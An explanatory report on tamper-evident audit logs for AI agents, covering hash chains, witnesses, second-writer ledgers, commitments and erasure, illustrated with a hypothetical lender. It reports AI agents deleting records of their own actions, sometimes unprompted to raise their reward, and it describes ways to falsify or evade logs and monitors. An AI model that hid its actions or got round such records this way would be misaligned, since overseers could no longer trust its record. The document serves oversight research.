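AI agents can be too numerous and short-lived to register one by one. An operator that starts 10,000 agents a day would create 3.65 million keys a year. No official could confirm that many fingerprints, although storing the keys would take only about 117 MB. Instead, the recorder can sign for all the agents and put the agent's identifier in each entry.

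Hood's design gives each agent a permanent identifier, the hash of the document that created it. But the draft has a circular step. The platform must log the document under its hash, get a receipt, insert the receipt into the document, and only then compute the identifier. Inserting the receipt changes the hash, so a reader searching the log for the final identifier would not find the original entry.

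### The regulator as a witness

Once the regulator has the lender's key, it can also act as a witness and sign each checkpoint that is consistent with the previous one. It needs a separate signing key for this from the one it uses for its list of keys, so that someone who stole the witness key couldn't register false operators. Readers must also be able to get the witness's public key, but Hood's draft leaves the publication of witness keys to a later version.

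By signing the checkpoint of 31 October, the regulator would vouch that it had seen the checkpoint by a certain time and that the log had only grown since the previous one. The signature would not mean that e6 is true, that the log is complete, or that the regulator approves of version 4.2 of the model. Customers could easily misunderstand a claim that "our regulator signs our AI log", so the regulator should publish what its signature means and stop operators from advertising it as an endorsement.

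A regulator that signs the log's checkpoints has a conflict of interest if it also investigates the lender. Suppose it read e3 in September, failed to notice that the lower threshold broke a promise, and now faces criticism. It might agree to sign a checkpoint for a rewritten log that hides its mistake. A regulator with a weak case might refuse to sign valid checkpoints and then accuse the lender of having an unwitnessed log.

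These risks are smaller if the regulator is one of several witnesses and the quorum rules neither require its signature nor let it settle a dispute alone. A separate department or public body could hold the witness key and publish every signature and refusal as it happens. The investigators would then have to use the same public record as the lender's lawyers.

### Why the regulator shouldn't have the signing key

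A regulator needs only the lender's verification key to continue checking the log if the lender closes. If it asked for and received the signing key, the log would no longer work as evidence for any reader because, as with a shared MAC key, nobody could tell whether the lender or the regulator had signed e3.

A regulator's promise never to use an operator's signing key wouldn't help much, because the regulator would find it hard to prove that no employee had used it. A store of signing keys from hundreds of operators would also be an attractive target, and a single break-in could cast doubt on all their logs.

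Austria's finance ministry receives a secret key from each business that decrypts the running total on receipts but can't sign anything. Inspectors can therefore read a business's sales, but customers can't. A regulator of AI systems could ask for decryption keys in the same way if it needed to read encrypted entries after an operator closed. The lender would keep the signing key, so it could not claim that the regulator had used it to write e3.

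## Whether the entries are true and none is missing

Suppose the lender refuses applicant C on 22 September, but the scoring system never sends the decision to the recorder. The next entry, e5, still follows e4, with the right position and hash. The regulator can check every signature, hash and checkpoint without finding a problem. The checks would also pass if the recorder had signed an entry stating that the lender approved C.

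Signatures therefore don't show whether the recorded events happened or whether every event was recorded. Financial auditors call the first question "occurrence" and the second "completeness" (Zhao 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). They test completeness by starting from outside evidence, such as a third party's confirmation, and looking for the matching entry in the books. For applicant C, that evidence could be the refusal letter.

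An entry can also be true but lack the detail needed to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data returned. It proposes measuring the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. An entry that read only "Application C: decided" would count towards the first measure but fail the second.

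Entries can go missing by accident, such as through a crash or an overloaded logger, or because they were deliberately removed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents deleted records of their own actions when asked to, and also without being asked when doing so raised their reward.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no amount of checking can establish completeness from the operator's log alone. Take the claim that every refusal in September went to an applicant whose score was below the threshold, and compare two possible histories:

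- **History 1:** the lender refuses applicant A, whose score was below the threshold, and logs it. There are no other refusals.
- **History 2:** the lender refuses A and logs it. It also refuses C, whose score was above the threshold, and leaves C out of the log.

The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the signed log is byte-for-byte identical in both. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. Only "undecidable" is never wrong, because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

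In symbols, let R(w) be the records an auditor reads in history w, and let V be the rule that turns records into a verdict. Zhao calls V sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, then:

V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂)) = undecidable

Adding hash chains or witnessed checkpoints to R changes nothing, because an omitted refusal affects neither the entries nor their root.

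Disproving a claim is easier than supporting it. One reliable record of C's refusal and score, along with the threshold in force, would contradict the lender's claim. To support the claim, an auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any improper refusal.

#### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof assumes that the operator may omit events but never invents them, though real operators can do both. Allowing for invented entries only adds possible histories, so it can't turn "undecidable" into "supported". But it could undermine some findings of "contradicted", because Zhao accepts an agent's own entry as evidence that the agent acted.

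Zhao also assumes that an independent writer keeps accurate records outside the control of the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it. The examples are a mail gateway and an authorisation server run by other teams in the same firm. These are independent enough if the suspect is the agent or its developers. If the suspect is the lender itself, its mail gateway no longer counts as independent, because the lender's managers can give orders to all of those teams.

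A sound rule must also never be wrong, which is stricter than ordinary auditing, where auditors work with samples and accept some risk of error. Zhao leaves sampling out. An auditor who phoned 200 applicants and found all their decisions in the log could reasonably conclude that the log is probably complete. The proof doesn't rule that out, but the evidence would come from the applicants, not the log.

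#### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao applies the method to a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each of these emails before the agent sends it. The auditor has three records: the agent's signed log, the authorisation server's list of approvals, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

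The agent's log passes every check and records three emails, but the gateway's list has four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no approval for the fourth email, but Zhao still classes it as undecidable because the auditor can't tell who sent it. The auditor could have identified the sender if the gateway had also recorded which program sent each email.

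For another email, the agent's log records that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching approval. If the server's list of approvals is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim that every email met the policy. Even a genuine approval would not show that the person understood what they were approving.

### What hash chains and careful readers miss

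*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, first posted in September 2026 and since revised) tested how far outsiders can check the records of real AI agents. Each agent runs inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. The harness also writes the record of the run.

A review of the source code of 16 agent frameworks, mostly for coding agents, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had no append-only log. The other three had one that the harness wrote itself, and one of those added its own checksum. A language model made the judgements and had to quote the relevant file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the last. The sample excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

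They then gave one of the harnesses, aider, a hash chain and modified it to write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, as it should, because each record was false before the harness computed any hashes.

#### Can a reader spot the changes?

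A careful reader might notice an inconsistency in a false record. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt 14 programming tasks, twice each. Eight tasks recreated faults from real software incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark. For 115 of the resulting records, they made a copy in which they removed, rewrote or invented one thing. They revised their method until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, couldn't pick the altered one significantly more often than chance.

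Three AI models and a panel of 20 people then read the records one at a time.

| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Unaltered records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 performed best overall but detected only about half of the altered records. Gemini detected more but also flagged two in five unaltered records.

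In 74% to 91% of runs, the models correctly named the software fault that the agent had been working on. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude judged 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and 7 of 14 records with a missing reply. With so few records, that difference is too small to show that Claude could tell the two kinds apart. It flagged all 14 invented paragraphs when asked the same question. Newer models may notice more rewrites and inventions, but by Zhao's argument no reader can detect an omission if the rest of the record is exactly what an honest run would produce.

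### A second writer

A second writer is a party outside the recorder's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built one by placing loggers at two points that a harness can't bypass. One logged every message between the harness and the model, and the other logged every program the harness started and every file it changed. They call the combined record a ledger.

Simple matching rules compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, so the result didn't depend on a reader's judgement. Anything found only in the ledger is an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record is an invention or a rewrite. The rules exempt the harmless text that harnesses sometimes add.

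The test on 84 new runs driven by GPT-5.5 was the fairest because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs began. An earlier test used 115 records from runs driven by DeepSeek.

| | GPT-5.5 runs | DeepSeek runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions caught | 19 of 19 | 38 of 43 |
| Rewrites caught | 16 of 17 | 28 of 28 |
| Omissions caught | 29 of 30 | 43 of 44 |
| All alterations caught | 64 of 66 | 109 of 115 |
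| Clean records wrongly flagged | 0 of 84 | 1 of 115 |

The single false alarm in the last column makes the rules look more accurate than they were, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing those records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the rules flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The GPT-5.5 runs don't have this problem, and they show that the method can work without false alarms. The DeepSeek runs suggest that each new record format will need some tuning.

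#### The calls that SWE-agent didn't record

The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejects a reply if a call contains an argument it doesn't accept, and again saves neither message.

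In 19 of 28 unmodified runs, SWE-agent's record lacked tool calls that the model had sent. In all, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing. Of these, 21 were in replies with several calls, 14 had an unacceptable argument, and 2 remain unexplained. The harness refused nearly all of the missing calls, so most were attempts that had no effect. They would still matter in an investigation. If an agent tried to delete a customer database and the harness refused only because the request came with two others, the record would not show the attempt.

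#### Attempts to defeat the ledger

Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the matching rules and the ledger, and asked it to add invented items to the record that the rules would miss. All 65 attempts using newly written text failed. But the model found that it could repeat a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all 35 attempts to do this passed. A stricter rule, under which each item in the ledger can support only one item in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records in one format.

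A harness could instead falsify what the model sees as well as the record, so that the ledger of messages contains the same false information. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it. The message log did not reveal the change, but the other logger had saved each test program's exit code, which shows whether the test failed. These codes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result.

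The ledger can't check the final output of a tool if the harness never sends that output back to the model. One of the two missed alterations was of this kind and changed "failed" to "passed" in the last message. The tests were also short, lasting at most seven minutes per run.

The researchers assume an honest operator, which is the most serious limit for a public log. A lender that runs its recorder and the second writer could falsify both. The model's provider can help because it has its own copy of each request. For the 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all of those matched too. An auditor who plans to rely on a provider needs an agreement about what the provider keeps and for how long.

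### Estimating how many entries are missing

If several incomplete logs cover the same events, an auditor can estimate how many events are missing from all of them. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate the size of a fish population from how many fish turn up in two separate catches.

Suppose an agent's activity logs contain 240 actions. The auditor also examines the end state, meaning the files and messages that exist after the run, and finds traces of 200 actions. Of these, 150 are in the activity logs and 50 are not. The end state therefore shows 150 of the 240 logged actions, or 62.5%. If it also shows 62.5% of the unlogged actions, the 50 it revealed are part of a total of 80, and 30 actions left no record anywhere. The general formula is:

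missing = (only in the end state × only in the logs) / in both = 50 × 90 / 150 = 30

Theodoro tested a version of this by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly killing the software that delivered the logs. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions left no record anywhere. The method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly linked to the laptop sleeping or running low on battery. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300 (89.7%), which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method meets it.

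Without the end state, the interval calculated from the two activity logs contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed the same actions from both logs.

The estimate can also be badly wrong without warning. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the end state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number in only 19% of trials and was barely wider than before. An operator that chooses what to hide would create this kind of pattern. Capture-recapture is therefore useful for measuring accidental losses, but a regulator shouldn't use it to clear an operator suspected of fraud.

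### Making the action wait for its record

Preventing the loss of entries is more useful than counting the missing ones afterwards. A system can save each entry to disk before taking the action it describes, so that a crash doesn't leave an action unrecorded.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that works this way. Before an AI agent uses a tool, it asks the service for permission:

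1. The service checks the request against the organisation's rules and decides whether to allow it.
2. It adds the decision to a hash chain in a database.
3. It waits for the database to confirm that the entry is on disk.
4. It sends the decision to the agent's software.

If anything fails before the third step is complete, the service replies that it is unavailable and gives no decision.

Shaw ran the service 70 times, five times with each of 13 kinds of fault and five times with none. The faults included database crashes, a frozen database, a broken network connection and a full disk. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 were refused because the service was unavailable, and 1,668 got no answer. A separate checker confirmed that every decision the service returned was in the chain exactly once.

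Shaw also tested a deliberately weakened setup, because a checker that finds no errors might be unable to detect them. The database confirmed each entry before it was on disk, a setting that some operators use for speed. Crashing the database lost 7 decisions that the service had already returned, at least one in each of five runs. Every hash chain still verified, because the lost entries were the newest. The agent could have acted on any of those decisions, and the log would not have shown it.

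#### A recorded decision may never have taken effect

Saving the entry first creates the opposite problem, a record of an action that didn't happen. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer even though their decisions were in the chain. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two seconds the agent's software normally waits. A reader who assumed every "allow" was carried out would overcount the completed actions.

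No design can remove this gap completely, because a connection can always fail between saving an entry and delivering the answer. The lender could add a second entry after each action to record the result. If an approval had no matching result, the regulator would know that the outcome is uncertain and could ask the applicant.

#### The cost in speed

One customer's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second across five repetitions (range 19.4 to 63.9), with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. Entries have to be added to a chain one at a time, and each occupied the chain for about 13 milliseconds, of which only about 2.5 were spent waiting for the disk. Customers have separate chains, so four customers together reached about three times the throughput of one.

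A lender that makes 1,000 decisions a day would never notice the limit of 58.5 a second, which is about five million a day. The distance to the database matters more, because each entry needs several exchanges between the service and the database. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange, the service delivered only about one decision a second.

If an AI system acted only after receiving an outside organisation's receipt, the operator would have no time to rewrite an entry after acting on it, but every decision would have to wait for a reply over the internet. A lender could accept that delay for each loan, but a trading system probably couldn't.

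#### What the test leaves out

Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so the speeds are only a rough guide to other systems. The faults stopped the database program but didn't cut the power or damage the disk. Shaw built both the service and the checker, and recommends that someone independent repeat the tests.

The test assumes an honest operator and accidental faults. A dishonest operator could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covers them, and sometimes several hundred entries were not yet covered. The test also assumes that every action goes through the service. If the lender's software can send a refusal letter without the service's permission, the service's record of its own decisions can be perfect and still contain nothing about applicant C.

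According to Shaw, the November 2026 version of Sharif's proposed logging format adds signed statements of completeness. A regulator could hold the lender to such a statement if C's letter turned up later. But the statement isn't evidence that the log is complete, because the lender could sign it in both of Zhao's histories.

### Whether to stop when recording fails

A system fails closed if it refuses to act when it can't record the action, and fails open if it acts anyway. Shaw's service supports both but fails open by default, so an operator that wants it to fail closed has to choose that option.

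The case for failing open is that stopping the system can do more harm than an incomplete log. Suppose the lender also uses an AI system to block fraudulent payments. If a full disk stopped the recorder and the system failed closed, thieves could empty customers' accounts before engineers freed up space. A hospital would similarly object to an alarm that stayed silent because its log was unavailable. Failing closed also turns every fault in the recorder into an outage. When the database crashed in Shaw's tests, more than nine in ten requests sent during the fault got no decision.

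Some designers of monitoring tools take the same view. NovaFabric, the open-source recorder for AI agents, fails open so that recording never stalls the agent. One proposed standard recommends failing open for tools that can observe but not block.

Failing open lets an attacker break the recorder first and then act without leaving a record. Failing closed lets the attacker shut the system down instead, but a shutdown is obvious. Records can also disappear unnoticed without an attacker. Shaw cites a company whose gateway for language models saved audit records in the background. The company found that the gateway's first version had been silently losing data in real use.

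Failing open does less damage if the agent's software saves a gap marker on its own disk before the action runs, noting that the action had no recorded decision. Shaw tested this with 17,810 calls while crashing the database, the permission service or a temporary data store. Every call that ran under the fail-open setting had a normal entry, a gap marker or both, and no call ran under the fail-closed setting without a recorded permission. In 65 cases a call had both, because the service recorded its decision after the agent's software had given up waiting. Adding the two totals would count those calls twice.

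Shaw didn't test what happens if the agent's own machine crashes. An agent or intruder that controls the machine could also delete the marker before it reaches the log.

The choice should depend on how much harm a delay would do. Loan applicants can wait ten minutes, so the lender's loan decisions should fail closed. Its fraud blocking should fail open with gap markers, and the lender should publish the number of markers each month. A sudden rise would show the regulator that the recorder was unreliable or that someone was deliberately breaking it.

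### Gateways, counterparties and attested recorders

Zhao recommends that every operator name a second writer for each important type of action and regularly compare the two records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but does not require a second writer or a comparison. The three main candidates for second writer can each record a different part of what an AI system does.

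#### A gateway that every action must pass

A gateway can record each email, payment or tool call as it leaves the operator's systems. Unlike an agent's own log, it can also block an action that has no matching entry. But it records only what passes through it, so the operator has to close every other route. Dai and colleagues did this by running each agent on an isolated network whose only exit was the logging point. In 84 runs, no connection bypassed the logging point.

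The gateway's count becomes unreliable if even a small share of actions bypass it. Theodoro simulated a gateway that numbered every action passing through it, while 5% of actions bypassed it. When an auditor used those numbers to estimate the total number of actions, the estimated interval almost never contained the true total.

A gateway can also record an action in too little detail. When Theodoro gave an agent a tool that runs many operations in one script, the agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions. The gateway logged each script as a single call, so a reader who counted calls would have missed most of what happened.

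If the lender runs the gateway itself, its managers can order staff to alter both records. An outside company would be more independent, but it would see customers' data and could halt the lender's business if it failed.

#### Counterparties' records

The people and organisations that an AI system deals with often have their own records, which can be compared with the log. Applicant C, for example, has a refusal letter. If the lender checks every applicant with a credit bureau, the bureau can count the checks. Suppose the bureau counts 1,000 checks in September, but the lender's log contains only 960 decisions. Some of the 40 missing applicants may have withdrawn, but the regulator can ask the lender to account for each one. The lender would find these outside records hard to falsify, because it would have to persuade a separate business or hundreds of customers to lie.

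An IETF draft on auditing AI agents builds on the same idea. It proposes that each party involved in an agent's work generate audit records, which auditors can link to trace who delegated what to whom.

The auditor may link the wrong records if an applicant's name is spelled differently in each or if two people apply for the same amount on the same day. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the interval contained the true total in 95% of trials when each action had an exact identifier, but in only 40% when records were matched by what they described. The lender and the bureau could solve this by sharing a reference number for each application.

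Counterparties have their own interests. An applicant, for example, might forge a letter to win compensation. The larger problem is that counterparties see only the events that reach them. No customer or credit bureau would notice if the lender left e5, its test of approval rates by age group, out of the log because the results looked bad.

#### Attested recorders

For internal events like e5, the regulator could require a recorder that runs on attested hardware. The hardware's chip signs a statement identifying the exact program the recorder is running. If the regulator has inspected that program and confirmed it records every test result, the lender can't secretly replace it with a version that skips the bad ones.

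The attestation covers the program but not the data it receives. The lender could run the age-group test on another computer and send the recorder only the tests whose results it likes. It could also send the recorder false results, much as Dai and colleagues fed false test results to their model. A flaw in the chip could let someone forge the attestation itself.

The protection is stronger if the AI system can't work without the recorder. Suppose the scoring model runs only inside the attested program, which signs each decision together with the model version and the threshold it used. The lender then couldn't use the model without producing an entry, and a false date on e3 would conflict with the thresholds recorded in the individual decisions. An employee could still refuse applicant C without using the model. The recorder would then have nothing to record, and the refusal letter would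 be the only evidence.

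## What the public can read and what stays private

Applicant C's refusal letter could prove that the lender left out an entry, but C may not want strangers to read it. Applicant A may feel the same about e2, which contains A's score. Because each signature covers only a hash of the content, the lender can keep such details private and still let outsiders check its log.

### Three degrees of openness

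An operator can publish full entries, hashes with a few facts beside them, or only checkpoints. For the lender, the choice has these effects:

| What the lender publishes | What the public can verify | What only the regulator can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Full entries | Signatures, order, and whether each logged decision followed the threshold in force | Whether entries match the lender's internal files |
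| Hashes with the date, type of entry and model version | Signatures, order, and when the model or threshold changed | Scores, threshold values, and whether decisions followed them |
| Checkpoints only | That the log has only grown, and its size | Everything in the entries |

If the log publishes full entries, a journalist could see that the lender approved applicant B at 615 two days after lowering the threshold to 600. If it publishes hashes and limited facts, the journalist would know that the threshold changed on 15 September, but not by how much. If it publishes only checkpoints, the journalist would see that the log held six entries on 30 September and eight on 31 October. In all three cases, applicant B can check e4 with a copy of the entry, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint.

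The lender could publish e1, e3 and e7 in full, since they describe the model and its settings, and only hashes of e2, e4 and e6, which concern applicants. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), a draft specification for a public register of a company's AI systems and the changes to them, makes a similar distinction. It bans model inputs and outputs from the register, even in hashed form.

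### Why a hash doesn't hide an identity number

A hash function is hard to reverse only when there are too many possible inputs to try. Suppose the lender published the SHA-256 hash of applicant A's identity number, which has nine digits. There are a billion possible numbers, from 000000000 to 999999999. An attacker hashes each one and compares the result with the published value. At 100 million hashes a second, this takes at most:

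10⁹ / 10⁸ = 10 seconds

On average the attacker finds the number in half that time. A modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second and finish in under a second. The attacker could also save all the hashes, which take up 32 GB, and use them to look up every other applicant in the log.

Hashing several facts together adds little protection when few combinations are possible. If scores run from 300 to 850, someone who knows the rest of A's record has only 1,102 combinations to try (551 scores times two outcomes).

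Inclusion proofs can leak in the same way. The proof for e3 contains a2, the hash of e2. If the lender signs only checkpoints, e2 has no signature that an outsider would also have to guess, so anyone who receives the proof for e3 can test guesses about applicant A against a2.

### Commitments

The remedy is to hash the data together with a random value. The result is called a commitment:

c = H(r ‖ d)

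Here d is the data and r is a random value, often called a salt, with a fixed length of at least 128 bits. The lender publishes c and keeps r and d private. An attacker who guesses the right identity number still can't confirm it without r. Trying all 2¹²⁸ possible values of r at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

To open the commitment in e2 to an auditor:

1. The lender sends the auditor r and d.
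2. The auditor computes H(r ‖ d) and compares it with the c in e2.
3. The auditor checks the signature on e2 and its inclusion proof.

The lender can't open e2 with a false score of 645, because that would take a hash collision. Reilly requires the auditor to also check that the record is in the register, since a correct opening shows only that someone signed a value.

Each commitment needs its own r. If the lender used the same one for applicants A and B, an auditor who opened A's entry could start guessing the contents of B's. The lender must also keep r for as long as anyone may need to check the entry. A lender with something to hide could claim to have lost it, and nobody could recompute it. To prevent this, the regulator could require the lender to deposit an encrypted copy of r and d with an archive as it writes each entry.

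### Opening one field at a time

A single commitment to the whole of e2 would force the lender to reveal A's identity number in order to prove A's score. Reilly's draft gives each field its own commitment:

c = H(n ‖ 0x00 ‖ s ‖ 0x00 ‖ v)

Here n is the field's name, s is its salt and v is its value. Because the hash includes the name, an operator can't present the commitment for one field as the opening of another. The commitments become the leaves of a small Merkle tree, whose root goes into the record.

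In Reilly's example, a company registers an assistant that sorts customer-support requests. The public can read that the system is in use, has human oversight, and processes personal data but doesn't use it for training. The company hides ten other fields behind commitments, including the regions where it processes data and the subcontractors that receive the data. A customer who asks about those two fields receives their values and salts, with Merkle paths to the root, and learns nothing about the other eight.

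The formula is flawed because the draft sets a minimum salt length but no fixed length, and a salt can contain a zero byte. A dishonest operator could choose a long salt and later claim that part of it belonged to the value, giving the same commitment two possible openings. A fixed salt length prevents this.

Each disclosure also comes in a signed wrapper that names the recipient, which Reilly expects to make leaks traceable. But the recipient can remove the wrapper and pass on the value, salt and path, which anyone can still check against the register.

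Sanitizable signatures are an older way to hide parts of a signed record. The signer marks the parts that a named censor may change, and the altered record still has a valid signature. *Blockchain-Envisioned Post-Quantum Secure Sanitizable Signature for Audit Logs Management* (Srivastava, Baidya and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version designed to resist quantum computers. The signer signs the fixed parts and the whole record separately, and the censor replaces only the signature on the whole record. The censor can replace text as well as remove it, so a refusal at 612 could become a refusal at 580. Commitments suit a public log better because they let the lender withhold a field but not change it.

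### One key for each event

An operator has to store the private content somewhere and control who can read it. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's content with its own key and stores it outside the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the keys in two steps from one master secret:

- **Key for epoch t:** K_t = HKDF(master, epoch_id_t)
- **Key for event i in that epoch:** k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event_id_i)

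HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from a secret. It works in only one direction, so someone with an event key can't calculate the epoch key or the key for any other event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can read only those events.

Surrendering an epoch key reveals much more, because its holder can derive every event key in that epoch. With the default of 100 events per epoch, if a court ordered the operator to hand over the epoch keys for three events in different epochs, it would get access to 300 events. The master secret would give it access to every event in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits disclosure only in a cooperative audit. An operator could instead give each event an independent random key, which would take 32 MB of storage per million events. There would then be no epoch key to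 surrender, although a court could still demand all the event keys.

### The right to verify without the right to read

An auditor may need to confirm that a log is intact without having clearance to read it. *PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) describes a record format for AI systems and robots that makes this possible. Each record has a readable header and a body that the operator can encrypt. The header contains the record's position, the time, the previous header's hash, and the length and hash of the encrypted body. An auditor can check the links across a million records by reading only the headers, without any key.

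PALA-1 doesn't sign each record, because it is meant for small devices. In tests on a workstation, signing took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing a header. Without those signatures, an operator could rebuild the whole chain, so Sparysh and Verteletskyi suggest sending a signed statement of the latest hash to an outside log where the device's owner allows it. The lender could split its records into header and body in the same way and sign each header.

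Hashing the encrypted body does not stop a dishonest operator from preparing two versions of the content. With AES-GCM, the cipher PALA-1 uses, the operator can construct a single encrypted text that decrypts without error to different results under two different keys, then wait for the investigation before choosing which key to hand over. The Flight Recorder avoids this by hashing the content before encryption, but Bindschaedler and colleagues describe no random value in that hash, so anyone with the event record can test guesses about short or predictable content. A commitment to the unencrypted content solves both problems.

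### Erasing data from a permanent log

Under European data-protection law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. But the lender can't remove e2 from the chain or recall the copies that readers have saved. It can instead keep A's data outside the log from the start, put only a commitment in e2, and later delete the data and r. The commitment remains and readers can still verify the log, but nobody can open e2 again.

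Reilly sets out this procedure and requires the operator to destroy backup copies too. The draft is inconsistent about whether people can still guess a value with few possibilities after the erasure. They can't if every copy of the salt is gone, because they need the salt to test a guess. However, an auditor who opened the field earlier may still have a copy.

An operator can also erase encrypted data by destroying the key. In PALA-1's published test data, destroying one key makes the body of record 3 permanently unreadable, but the chain of twelve records can still be verified. How much data is erased depends on how the operator assigns keys. If the lender used one key for each day's records, erasing A's record would also erase those of everyone else who applied that day. The lender shouldn't publish the encrypted bodies in any case, because a stranger's copy would become readable if the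 key leaked or someone broke the cipher.

The Flight Recorder makes erasure harder. Deleting an event key doesn't make the event unreadable, because the operator can derive the key again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or replace the epoch's key material, which means re-encrypting any events it wants to keep. But under their formula, the operator can also regenerate the epoch key from the master secret, so it would have to replace that secret as well. The hash of the unencrypted content would also remain, and people could still test guesses about the content against it.

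In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board treated hashes of personal data as generally still personal data, even though they look random. It advised organisations to keep the data itself off the chain, and to design the system so that deleting what they store elsewhere makes what remains on the chain anonymous. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the person, but not for a recipient that can't.

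On that reasoning, the commitment in e2 is personal data for the lender as long as the lender has r. After the lender destroys r and A's file, the commitment is much closer to anonymous, but the date and outcome beside it could still identify A. Reilly knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether a leftover commitment satisfies a duty to erase. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no legal claim for their method, because the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether the surrounding data can be linked to a person. The safest choice is to keep entries about individuals out of the public log and publish only the checkpoints that cover them.

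Erasure can also help an operator hide misconduct. If A later sued over the refusal, the lender might already have deleted the evidence at someone's request. A signed deletion entry would show that e2 had been deleted, but not what it contained. The regulator could require notice before any deletion and keep a copy until the deadline for complaints has passed.

### What timing and volume reveal

Commitments hide the content of entries but not their number, timing or length. Suppose A's neighbour knows that A applied for a loan on 8 September. The log has only one entry for that day, e2, and the lender has labelled it "refused", so the neighbour learns the outcome without breaking any cryptography.

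A record's length can reveal the outcome even without a label. The record of A's refusal shown earlier is 52 bytes long, and the same record with "approved" in place of "refused" is 53. In PALA-1, AES-GCM encryption adds 28 bytes to each, so the bodies would be 80 and 81 bytes, and the readable header includes the length. Padding every body to the same size prevents this. Sparysh and Verteletskyi acknowledge that readable headers also reveal timing, which component acted, and how actions are related.

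Companies can reveal business information in the same way. Reilly warns that readers would learn of an incident from a burst of suspension entries before the company announced it, and that the number of registered systems shows how widely a company uses AI. A competitor could estimate the lender's weekly loan volume from the size of each checkpoint.

Reilly recommends publishing entries in batches on a fixed schedule and filling in optional fields even when they are empty. If the lender also delayed its checkpoints, it would have more time to rewrite entries undetected. It could instead send witnesses a checkpoint every hour and add dummy entries so that every hour had the same number of entries. The regulator could open the dummy entries and exclude them, but the public could no longer count the lender's decisions.

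### Public records already in use

A few AI companies already publish records that outsiders can check. The table describes three of these records as the companies set them up in 2024 and 2025.

| Record | Signed | Append-only | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute log | Yes | Yes | Software on Apple's AI servers |
| Signed model releases | Yes | Only if the maker also uses a public log | The files of a released model |
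| xAI's Grok prompts | No signature required | No | Standing instructions to the chatbot |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process. Apple lists every production version of the servers' software in a public log, and the phone sends a request only to a server that proves it is running a listed version. The phone enforces logging much as Chrome does for website certificates. Apple also promised to publish the software for inspection within 90 days of listing it. Users can learn from the log which program handled their requests, but not how the model answered them.

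Signed model releases let users check that their files are the ones the model's maker published. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this. One signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files. The maker can record the signature in Sigstore's public append-only log or sign with its own key and not use the log. If it uses only its own key, it could sign two different models under the same name and give them to different users.

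xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot, Grok, after someone changed them without authorisation on 14 May 2025. The change made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI put the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where readers can compare versions. GitHub's version history links changes by hash, but the account's owner can replace that history. The repository also provides no evidence that Grok is running the published prompt, so an employee who made another unauthorised change could leave the public copy as it was. To expose such a change, xAI would need a recorder that signs the prompt as the model receives it.

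### Trade secrets and security

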